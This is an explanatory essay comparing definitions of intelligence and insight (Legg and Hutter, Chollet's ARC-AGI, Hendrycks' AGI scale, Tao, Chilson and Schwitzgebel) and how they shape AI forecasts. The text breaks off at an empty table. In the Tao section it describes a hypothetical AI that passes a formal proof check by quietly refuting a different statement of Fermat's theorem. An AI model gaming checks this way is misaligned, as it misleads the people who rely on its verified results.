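# Intelligence and insight: what the word "intelligence" measures, and how its ambiguity affects AI forecasts

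## What "intelligence" and "insight" mean

Intelligence is a broad term for the capacity to learn, reason, solve problems and cope with unfamiliar situations. Psychologists have tested it in people for over a century, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried since the 1950s to build machines that have it. Neither field has agreed on a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) recalls a 1986 report in which two dozen prominent psychologists all defined it somewhat differently.

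The disagreement over what "intelligence" means does little harm in everyday talk, but it matters for AI forecasts. It is partly about whether intelligence covers only how well a mind performs tasks set by others, or also how good its own ideas are. The forecast "AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030" could turn out true under one definition and false under the other.

Two imaginary systems illustrate the gap. System A solves 95% of the problems people give it, in fields such as mathematics and physics, but never proposes anything new. System B solves 60% of the same problems, but about once a month it proposes a conjecture (an unproven claim) that specialists find worth pursuing. Which system is more intelligent?

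### Ability, process and product

If intelligence is an ability, it is what a mind can do on demand, and A leads 95 to 60 on set problems. This narrow sense is usually called task ability, meaning how well a person or system performs on a stated range of tasks, however it gets the answers. But proposing a conjecture is also a task, and if the range includes it, someone has to decide how much it counts.

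Let *w* be the share of the total score that comes from set problems, and suppose the scorer gives B full marks for its conjectures and A none. A then scores 0.95*w* and B scores 0.60*w* + (1 − *w*), so A scores higher if *w* is above roughly 0.74, and B if it is below. If a stricter scorer thinks one conjecture a month deserves only half marks, the crossover falls to about 0.59, even though neither system has changed.

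The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think this is true in general. Any single score for general intelligence needs a list of task types and a weight for each, and they argue that for every such scheme there is another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different result. The argument applies only when each system is better than the other at some tasks, because if one is better at everything, no choice of weights can reverse the order. They expect AI to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others.

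Even if A never proposes anything new, it may be able to. Perhaps nobody ever asked it for a conjecture. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 philosophy paper by Ned Block, distinguishes a capacity from a disposition. An intelligent being may have the capacity to act intelligently and still not do so, because it is paralysed or sees no advantage in it.

Block's main subject, though, is intelligence as a process, or how a mind reaches its answers. He imagined a machine that converses as sensibly as any person but only looks up its replies in an immense store of prepared conversations. He argued that the machine's internal processing shows that it has no intelligence. He thought Martians with quite different mental machinery could be fully intelligent, so he did not require the processing to be human-like. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic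 behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

Chollet has a more practical reason to care about process. He points out that engineers with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can get a system to any level of skill at a given task. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, and so has shown a general ability to learn. A chess program can play well without showing this ability, because its skill may come from its programmers' intelligence. Comparing A and B therefore requires knowing how A reached 95%. If its builders trained it on near-copies of the problems, that score is weak evidence of intelligence in this sense, and B's 60% on unfamiliar problems could be stronger evidence.

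People also use the word for a product, the ideas a mind yields, as when they call a theory a work of great intelligence. In this sense B leads, with about twelve fruitful conjectures a year to none. Judging a mind by its products can be misleading, because luck also produces good results. In a discussion under *The Futility of Intelligence*, a forum post by the pseudonymous XiXiDu, one commenter notes that of sixteen equally competent generals, one will on average win four even battles in a row and look like a genius. One fruitful conjecture from B might also be luck, but a steady run of them is much harder to attribute to chance.

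### Two meanings of "insight"

Psychologists use "insight" to mean a mental event. In the candle problem, a standard laboratory puzzle, people get a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and have to attach the candle to a wall. They solve it when they stop seeing the box as packaging and realize it can be a shelf, which they can empty, tack to the wall and stand the candle in.

Doulfoukar, Pezzulo and Stuyck (2026), in *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, describe two components of such an event: the "Aha!" experience, which is sudden, confident and pleasant, and restructuring, an abrupt shift from a misleading picture of the problem to one that leads to the solution. Researchers still dispute how closely the two are linked. Some studies find that restructuring can be gradual, and one recent study argues that an "Aha!" experience can occur without it.

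Scientists usually use "insight" to mean an idea that changes how a problem is understood, and so lets people explain or do something they couldn't before. Natural selection is an insight in this sense, whatever Darwin felt when he thought of it. This meaning overlaps with the Aha moment, and writers often credit Aha moments with major breakthroughs; *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation* mentions relativity and PCR, a method for copying DNA. But someone who solves the candle problem has an Aha moment that adds nothing to science, and a great idea can take years of slow work without one.

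From here on, "insight" has the scientist's meaning unless it is labelled "psychological" or "Aha". One advantage of this meaning is that we can ask whether a machine has had an insight without first deciding whether it feels anything. The philosopher of cognitive science Margaret Boden treats creativity similarly in *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004). She grants for the sake of discussion that computers cannot "really" be creative, then looks at whether their ideas at least appear to be creative.

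### What makes an idea good

Insights differ in quality, and at least four things go into it: novelty, correctness, depth and consequences.

Boden calls an idea P-creative (psychological) if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and H-creative (historical) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl is no less imaginative because Shakespeare had the idea first.

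Suppose B's conjecture for March turns up in a journal from 1974. It then loses most of its value as a contribution to mathematics, but it is still just as good as evidence of what B can do, provided the article wasn't in B's training data. If B was trained on a large part of the written record, the article could well have been included.

An idea that feels right still needs to be checked. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* reports Poincaré's observation that Aha feelings can accompany ideas that turn out to be wrong. For some kinds of puzzle, though, the feeling does predict a correct answer.

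A creative idea is deeper the more it changes existing ways of thinking. Boden describes three ways to reach one. The first is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. The second is to explore a "conceptual space", a structured style of thought such as the sonnet or a theory in chemistry, and find something the style already allowed. The third, which produces the deepest ideas, is to change the space itself so that people can have thoughts that were impossible within the old one.

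The border between exploring a space and altering it is less sharp than it sounds. The AI researcher Alan Bundy uses rugby as an example in his comment on *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), in which Boden restates her account. A team that finds a new tactic explores the space of play. The board that rewrites the rules alters that space, but it also explores a higher one, the space of possible rules. Depth therefore depends partly on which space one considers.

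An idea's consequences are what it makes possible. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, defines insight in these terms, as a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. For example, proof by contradiction, in which one assumes the opposite of a claim and derives an absurdity, made thousands of later proofs easier.

An idea can do well by one of these criteria and badly by another. Boden mentions physicists' comparison of the atom to the solar system, which in her terms combines familiar ideas. The comparison is wrong, since electrons do not travel round the nucleus like planets, but it led to a good deal of physics. Consequences also take time to appear, so nobody could have judged whether B's conjectures were fruitful on the day B produced them.

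### Constructs, operational definitions and benchmarks

Psychologists call intelligence a construct, meaning that they can't observe it directly and have to infer it from performance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any one thing lies behind the performances. They argue that working out the shapes of objects in a cluttered room and solving a verbal puzzle both take very complex processing, but that it isn't clear the two belong in one category.

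To measure a construct, researchers need an operational definition, which states the procedure for deciding whether, or how much, a term applies. The best-known candidate in AI is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. If the test is read as an operational definition, being intelligent just means passing it. Block objects that this makes the test correct by definition, so it becomes absurd to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed did so for some irrelevant reason.

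Research on psychological insight had a related problem. For a long time, many experimenters assumed that anyone who solved a so-called insight problem had used insight, without checking whether an Aha moment had occurred. *The Penny Drops*, a paper on cryptic crosswords, describes the resulting circular definition, in which insight problems are those that require insight, and insight is what happens when people solve them.

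AI researchers mostly rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In Chollet's account, a system produces outputs for inputs whose desired outcome is known. That makes benchmarks inexpensive to run, repeatable and the same for every system. This kind of benchmark can easily produce A's 95%, but it can't score B's conjectures, because the answer key doesn't include ideas that nobody has had.

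A test's construct validity is how well it measures the property it is supposed to measure, and a high score does not guarantee that validity. Chollet built a benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, to detect fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. He wrote in 2025 that passing it shows a system has more than zero fluid intelligence but reveals little about how intelligent the system is (quoted in Willison, 2025).

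### AGI and the 2030 forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI of roughly human breadth and level, but its definitions conflict. Google DeepMind's researchers, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, describe it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Other definitions are based on the share of economically useful human work that a system can do.

With so much room for choice, people can disagree about whether AGI already exists. Chen, Belkin and colleagues said that it does in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a response in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, objected that success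 on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence, so the two sides could accept all the same test scores and still disagree.

The 2030 forecast has the same weakness. Imagine that in 2030 a successor to System A solves 99% of a wide range of set problems on which the best human specialists manage 90%, and that it has still not had one idea that changed how specialists see their subject. A forecaster who meant ability was right, and one who meant product was wrong. One who meant process will want to know how much training the system needed. ("Human" is loose as well: it could mean the average adult, the best scientist or everyone together.)

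XiXiDu's post recommends crossing out "intelligence" wherever it appears and checking whether the sentence has lost anything. Doing this to a forecast might leave "AI will surpass humans by 2030", which doesn't specify what AI will be better at. A commenter replied that "intelligent" is no emptier than "fast", which does help to explain why a cheetah wins a race. That seems right, but "fast" is similarly incomplete without a distance, since a cheetah beats any human over 400 metres but would lose a marathon to a good runner.

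### Does intelligence include insight?

On one view, having good new ideas is part of what "intelligent" means, so System A lacks part of intelligence however many problems it solves. Boden's account supports this view. She treats creativity as an aspect of human intelligence in general and holds that it draws on everyday abilities such as conceptual thinking, memory and self-criticism. Common usage also supports it, since people who call Einstein intelligent are thinking of relativity, and few of them know how he did in examinations.

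The opposing view is that "intelligence" should mean task ability, and that insight needs a separate name and measure. Someone can hold this view and still think insight is the more important of the two. The main argument is that people who agree on little else can agree that A solved 95 problems out of 100, but they have no similar basis for agreeing about insight. In the National Humanities Center essay, Boden observes that creativity by definition involves value, and that because values vary, many arguments about creativity stem from disagreements about value. If insight is part of intelligence, arguments about intelligence will stem from those disagreements too. Besides, most people never have an idea that is new to history, and nobody concludes from this that they are unintelligent.

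Defenders of the broad view can answer that last point by requiring only ideas that are new to the thinker, which Boden thinks everyone has to some degree. But System A may already meet that standard, since it arguably produces something new to itself when it solves a problem unlike any it has seen before. Requiring ideas that are new to history would exclude most people as well as System A.

Many of the hopes and fears that people attach to the phrase "more intelligent than any scientist" concern new theories, medicines and weapons. A forecaster who takes the narrow view, using "intelligence" to mean only task ability, has to argue separately that enough task ability will lead to them.

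## What the main definitions of intelligence say about insight

Anyone who defines intelligence precisely enough to measure it has to decide whether and how to count insight. AI researchers have made very different choices, which two questions help distinguish. Does a good new idea, like one of System B's conjectures, raise a system's score? Does another system score just as well if it gets the same results by brute force, by trying every possibility or looking up stored answers?

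### Legg and Hutter: reward in every environment

The most general definition is an equation. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then put it into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

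Here π (pi) is the agent, which is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far, such as a program or a person pressing keys. An environment, μ (mu), is something like a game or a simulated world that returns an observation and a reward after each action. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, where total reward is capped at 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count most. The symbol Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward stays within the cap. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's "universal intelligence".

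There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all carry the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, but the expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, and gives 58 for k = 5. The correct answer on an IQ test is 10, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that likewise favours agents who assume the simple rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. One reason for doubt is that the environments an agent will actually meet may not be the simple ones.

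For example, suppose there are only two environments, one of complexity 2 and one of complexity 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. System A scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one. System B scores 0.5 in the simple environment and 1.0 in the complex one.

- A: 0.9 × 1/4 + 0 × 1/32 = 0.225
- B: 0.5 × 1/4 + 1.0 × 1/32 ≈ 0.156

A ranks higher, although only B scores above zero in the complex environment. B's perfect score there adds only as much to its total as an extra 0.125 in the simple environment would, so to overtake A, B would have to raise its score in the simple environment from 0.5 to above 0.775. The effect becomes extreme with more complex environments. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe, about as much as a dozen characters of text, has a weight of roughly 8 × 10^(−31), so a breakthrough that helps only there hardly changes the total.

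The formula does not neglect hard problems in general, because complexity is different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing performs perfectly in it. Conversely, a problem that takes a few lines to state can go unsolved for centuries. Some ideas, such as proof by contradiction, would also raise an agent's reward in a great many environments, including simple ones.

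Insight therefore counts in this definition only through the reward it brings. Legg and Hutter say as much in reply to the objection that they leave out creativity. They expect creativity, suitably defined, to help an agent adapt to challenging environments, and they consider it irrelevant wherever it makes no measurable difference. For B's conjectures to count, some environment would have to reward them, and its program would need a rule for distinguishing fruitful conjectures from sterile ones. A simulated community of mathematicians might serve as such an environment, but it would be so complex that its weight would be negligible.

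Legg and Hutter discuss Block's imaginary machine, which converses by looking up its replies, and write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. They also refuse to judge intelligence relative to the resources a mind uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

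AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score, so by this definition nothing can be more intelligent. Before each move, AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced what it has seen, weighs them by simplicity, works through all possible futures and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. This is brute force taken to its limit, and no computer could run it. AIXI would arrive at Newton's laws if they were the shortest account of its observations, but only because they had been among its candidates from the start.

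Two kinds of brute force score badly on Υ. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion by searching through moves, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. Trial and error within an environment also lowers Υ, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards in the meantime. Unlimited search between actions does not lower Υ.

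Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment, a researcher would have to run every shorter program and see what it produces. Some of these programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which ones. A researcher with a 40-bit program for an environment knows that K is at most 40, but may never be able to rule out that a 30-bit program that is still running will eventually describe the same environment.

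K also depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Another language could swap the complexities in the toy case, so that A would score about 0.028 and B about 0.266. Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings can change in this way. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple, but knew of no elegant solution.

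Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that all this makes it hard to build a practical test. The usual workaround is to sample some environments and use a measure of complexity that includes a program's running time, which makes the measure computable. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe, had already done this for letter sequences. One of its easier items is "a, d, g, j", and the answer is m. Every item has one explanation that is clearly simpler than the others, which makes the scoring objective but also means that the test's author knew every answer in advance.

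### Chollet: efficiency in learning

Chollet finds two ideas in Legg and Hutter's definition that researchers often fail to distinguish. "Achieve goals" refers to skill, and "a wide range of environments" refers to adapting to unfamiliar situations. He traces the emphasis on skill to Marvin Minsky, who in 1968 described AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence in people. John McCarthy emphasized tasks that a machine has never seen and that nobody has prepared it for.

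Chollet sides with McCarthy and defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Measuring it must account for the scope of the tasks, how unfamiliar they are, what the system knew at the outset, and how much experience it needed. Suppose two programs reach the same strength at a new board game, one after 50 practice games and the other after five million. If they began with the same knowledge, the quicker learner is more intelligent. Needing massive practice therefore makes a system less intelligent under Chollet's definition, but under Legg and Hutter's only if the practice reduces its reward.

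A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and generate further examples that a given set of judges can't tell from the originals. Under this definition, a system that memorises or enumerates can qualify as intelligent, and learning speed is a separate dimension.

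Ng's definition also covers some new ideas. If a system is given a horse as an example of something that carries people and comes up with the car, it has shown intelligence. Ng recognises that the judges are the weak point, because they can no longer assess a system's work once the differences in quality are too subtle for them to detect.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests put his definition into practice. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Solving a puzzle takes something like a small insight, since the solver has to see what kind of change the rule makes. In Boden's terms, the insight is P-creative, meaning new to the person who has it, but it can't be new to history because the puzzle's designer thought of the rule first.

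The designers meant the puzzles to be easy for people and to resist memorisation and brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, describes how developers still overcame ARC-AGI-1 by using more and more computation. ARC-AGI-2 was created in response, and the best entry in its 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. A percentage alone can therefore hide what Chollet wanted to measure. However, the survey compares cost with performance, and a system that is cheap to run may still have needed a vast amount of training.

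In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. The accompanying paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists several resources an intelligent system should minimise, including data, time, computation and risk, then combines them into one measure, the number of moves players need to solve a game the first time they play it. An AI beats the test when it needs no more moves than people do, averaged over games it has never seen.

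A model's score can also depend on its harness, the software that passes observations to it and carries out its moves. Suppose a model scores 60% with a plain harness and nearly 100% with one that also helps it keep track of a long game. Which score measures the model's intelligence depends on what we count as part of the system. If engineers had built knowledge of such games into the harness, Chollet's argument that built-in knowledge can raise skill without raising intelligence would apply, and the engineers would deserve the credit. Help with keeping track of a long game is more general, and closer to letting a person take notes. But the human players organised their own memories, so a model that needs help to do this lacks an ability they had.

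Even the lower score would be strong evidence against the idea that AI systems can only repeat what they have memorised, provided the games were new to the model. It would be weaker evidence that the model didn't use brute force, which is how AIXI would do very well on the test if anyone could build it. Because the test counts moves, a system can search millions of possibilities before each move and still tie with a player who saw the solution immediately.

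*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises two further objections. The definition is so closely tied to one class of abstract puzzle that it may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than intelligence. It also leaves open whether intelligence requires more than performing when prompted. Whether A counts as intelligent depends on the answer, because A learns quickly when someone gives it a problem but otherwise proposes nothing.

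### Hendrycks and colleagues: an educated adult's abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) started from the tests that psychologists give to people. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. They break these abilities down using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up by studying which test scores rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and many narrow ones below those. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues began with sixteen broad abilities and left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

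The ten that remain carry ten points each, and a total of 100 means AGI. The paper gives scores for two OpenAI models:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
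| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are still in use, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* uses scores from the same table. But the score of 57 belongs to a model released in August 2025, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

None of the ten domains directly tests the ability to make discoveries, though two of their components come close. Induction, worth four points, is the ability to find the rule behind a phenomenon, but the test items are puzzles whose answers the examiners already know. Fluency, worth six, is the ability to produce many ideas quickly. A typical item asks for as many uses of a pencil as possible, and the usefulness of the ideas hardly affects the score. GPT-5 got two of the four points for induction and four of the six for fluency. GPT-4 also got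 four for fluency, so the large improvement in mathematics between the two models came with no gain in fluency.

If GPT-5 had also come up with a new theory of gravity, its total would still have been 57. A system could reach 100 without ever having an idea that was new to anyone else. A brilliant theorist who could not form new long-term memories would score at most 90, whatever she discovered.

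Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they intended this. They say they measure abilities educated people commonly have, and they exclude both the combined expertise of all such people and specialised know-how of economic value. Most educated adults never discover anything, so a test of whether an AI is their equal need not include discovery. A score of 100 therefore would not show that the system can do what great scientists do. By contrast, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, requires a discovery before he will call a system AGI.

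The omission is hard to repair because psychologists derived the ten domains from how people perform on tests, which consist mostly of questions that somebody can mark. Test results provide hardly any evidence of an ability that shows itself only when a person makes a discovery that changes a field, perhaps once in a lifetime. Adding an eleventh domain for discovery would require a different kind of evidence.

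Hendrycks and colleagues try to keep out brute force by testing narrow abilities one at a time, because a system can solve broader tasks by compensating for abilities it lacks. They specify kinds of task and publish no fixed set of questions, so developers have no answer key to train on. But an objection that Legg and Hutter raised in 2007 still applies. IQ testing relies on the assumption that the person taking the test is not a bundle of special-purpose programs for number series and verbal analogies. This is a safe assumption about people, but a computer could be exactly such a bundle and score respectably while being nearly useless at anything else. Whether a test that works for people measures the same thing in a machine is a question of construct validity.

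Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage gets nine points towards AGI from the two, although it can't retain anything new from one session to the next. He adds that many models "fake persistence" with very long inputs or external look-up. The same objection applies to insight, which has a weight of zero. The ranking of A and B in section 1 depended on how much a conjecture was worth, and on this scale it is worth nothing, so A ranks higher.

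### Tao: cleverness without understanding

In December 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that current AI tools may be leading to "artificial general cleverness" rather than general intelligence. The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* reports that he means an ability to solve complex problems by partly improvised methods, which may rely on chance, raw computing power or training data. He argues that cleverness and intelligence go together in people but not in AI. He finds the resulting technology useful and impressive but also "fundamentally unsatisfying and disappointing".

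*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) explains why a correct proof can still disappoint a mathematician. Experienced readers judge a proof partly by what the paper calls its smell. A good proof gives a sense of why the result holds, which step mattered most and whether the method might work elsewhere. An AI trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but teach the reader very little. The paper's main example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, whose computer-verified solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad contained redundant or inexplicable steps. This example shows that such proofs exist, but it covers only one system from two years ago and doesn't show how common they are now.

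Tao noted that cleverness works best when strict checks reject wrong answers. Such checks ensure only one of the qualities that make an idea good, its correctness, and only for the statement they are given. Klowden and Tao illustrate this with Fermat's last theorem, according to which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. Some mathematicians count 0 as a natural number, and an AI that did the same could set a = 0 and b = c = 1 and present a formally certified proof that the theorem is false. Anyone who understood the problem would see at once that the AI had refuted a different statement.

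One objection to Tao's distinction is that people also rely on random search and borrowed methods. Physicists used the solar system as a model for the atom. Mathematicians try special cases, reuse tricks from older proofs and pursue failed approaches, most of which they leave out when they publish. If such methods ruled out intelligence, much of the history of mathematics would not count as intelligent work. Klowden and Tao themselves acknowledge that people sometimes succeed through rote memory or lucky association, and that we judge an AI far more harshly for doing the same.

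This objection succeeds against any definition based only on where an idea came from, but it is much weaker against one based on what the solver has learned. Suppose System A and a mathematician each prove the same theorem after ten thousand failed attempts. The mathematician can now say which step made the difference, and she uses it to prove a related theorem in an afternoon. If A can do this too, its failures are no reason to deny that it had an insight. If A needs another ten thousand attempts to prove the related theorem, it probably found the first proof without understanding the idea behind it.

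Tao's distinction is more useful in this form, because we can test it without looking inside the machine. But it no longer separates people from AI in principle, since an AI could pass the test. Klowden and Tao recognise this. They write that for now we can ask whether a system can explain and defend the thinking behind its work, but they wonder whether people would change the test again once AI passes it. This happened with chess, which people stopped treating as a measure of intelligence when computers got good at it. Klowden and Tao warn against an ever-shorter list of things that only humans can do, and they prefer to put human and artificial intelligence in the same category while recognising that the two differ in many ways.

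### Chilson and Schwitzgebel: no single quantity

Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that these differences add up to more or less intelligence overall. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. The wording is close to Legg and Hutter's, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel refuse to reduce intelligence to a single number because they think any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

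Legg and Hutter's formula is probably the most serious attempt to prove them wrong. Its weights come from the theory of computation rather than from any culture or species. Yet changing the reference machine reversed the order of A and B. Defenders can reply that the toy case exaggerates the problem, since it has only two environments and neither system is at all general, and that very capable agents would be ranked much the same under any sensible reference machine. Legg and Hutter expected this but didn't prove it, so the charge of arbitrariness still stands for systems with uneven abilities, which are the ones people argue about.

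Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is less secure where it cites Howard Gardner's view that human abilities are largely separate and correlate poorly. Legg and Hutter, in their survey of the psychology, report that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they are unsure how much lasting influence Gardner's theory will have among specialists. This matters less for AI, because a pattern in human test scores may not hold for a machine with a different design and history. IQ scores are therefore a poor guide to what else an AI can do.

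Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", meaning that its strengths and weaknesses fall into patterns we aren't used to. Their main example is image classifiers, which can mistake one object for a very different one after a change to the picture that no person would notice. Critics have concluded from such mistakes that the classifiers understand nothing. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which indicated that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. They add that humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

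On this account, an AI might have a first-rate insight and make a ridiculous mistake in the same field on the same day, and neither would offset the other. Insight would probably be several of the many dimensions of intelligence rather than just one, since an AI could be good at making conjectures in number theory without being good at devising theories of disease. Brute force also counts as intelligence with respect to whatever goals it achieves. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily we fail to appreciate what it is doing. If B's conjectures rested on patterns that no mathematician could perceive, specialists might well dismiss the best of them.

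On this view, whether an AI system is more intelligent than any scientist has no general answer unless one side is better at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this and hold that such comparisons always depend on which goals and environments one is interested in. Someone who cares about discovery can compare AI systems with scientists on that alone.

| Account | What it counts | Where a new idea would register | Does brute force do as well? |
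|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Expected reward over all computable environments | Only in the extra reward it brings | Yes, if the search takes place between actions |
| Chollet | Efficiency in learning unfamiliar tasks | In working out a rule the test's designers already know | No in principle, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of an educated adult, equally weighted | Nowhere directly; induction and fluency come closest | Possibly, if special-purpose programs can answer the items |
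| Tao | Understanding, as opposed to clever problem-solving | In what the solver can explain and reuse | No, unless understanding comes out of the search |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Success at many kinds of goal, with no overall score | On one or more of many dimensions | Yes, for the goals it achieves |

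## How an operational definition turns intelligence into a number

To score an AI system, researchers have to turn a definition of intelligence into a procedure. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a scientific concept means nothing more than the operations scientists use to apply it, so "length" means what one finds by laying a measuring rod along an object. Einstein had shown him why this mattered by asking how anyone would check that two distant events happened at the same time, an idea physicists had assumed they understood.

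The psychologist Edwin Boring had already defined intelligence this way in a 1923 magazine article, where he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. He wanted psychologists to begin with a narrow definition that they could all apply, and to widen it as they learned more, though people often quote his remark as a joke at psychology's expense.

Alan Turing did something similar for machines in 1950. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game now called the Turing test. He could then make the testable prediction that in about fifty years, a computer would play so well that an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes of questions. To check a prediction that machines would "think" by 2000, people would first have to agree on something like Turing's rules.

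### One concept, several tests

The standard objection to Bridgman is that every new test would define a new concept. Astronomers can't lay rods from here to the Moon, so they use light and geometry, and Bridgman accepted that their "length" is strictly a different concept that ought to have its own name. By the same rule, two IQ tests with different questions measure two different things. Psychologists could then never say that one was the better test of intelligence, and correcting a bad question would produce a test of something else.

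The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed an alternative to operational definitions in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They treated a test score as fallible evidence of a construct, which gets its meaning from a network of claims about how it relates to other things. For intelligence, the network might include claims that children's scores rise with age and that people with high scores learn new jobs faster. If such predictions come true, researchers can be more confident in both the test and the theory. If one fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault. One test can therefore measure the same construct better than another, and researchers can discover that a test they trusted was measuring something else, such as vocabulary.

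Temperature is an encouraging precedent. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so thermometers made with them disagree a little. Physicists treated both as measuring the same quantity, and improved their theory and instruments together until they had a scale that depended on neither liquid. But intelligence may turn out to be more like hardness. Engineers measure hardness by scratching a material, pressing a point into it or bouncing a weight off it, and they have kept separate scales because the results don't always convert neatly.

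The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a third approach, explication, in which a vague everyday concept is replaced with a more exact one for a particular purpose. His example was zoologists replacing the everyday concept of "fish", which once included whales, with a narrower one. A good explication is similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful and as simple as the other three allow. Explications can be more or less useful for a given purpose, but not true or false. For instance, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that a definition of AGI meant for forecasting should follow measurable trends, while one meant to trigger safety precautions can tolerate false alarms. Likewise, a definition of intelligence that leaves out insight might work well for predicting how much programming AI will do but poorly for predicting new physics.

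### Choosing the construct

To turn the word "intelligence" into a number, researchers choose a construct, sample tasks, fix a scoring rule, aggregate the results and interpret the scale. Those who choose differently at any of these steps can get different results for the same system.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint by J. E. Aguilera Briones, illustrates the first step. It checks the claim that current AI systems are already AGI, because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition and one position that rejects the exercise.

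| What the definition counts | Is the claim correct? |
|---|---|
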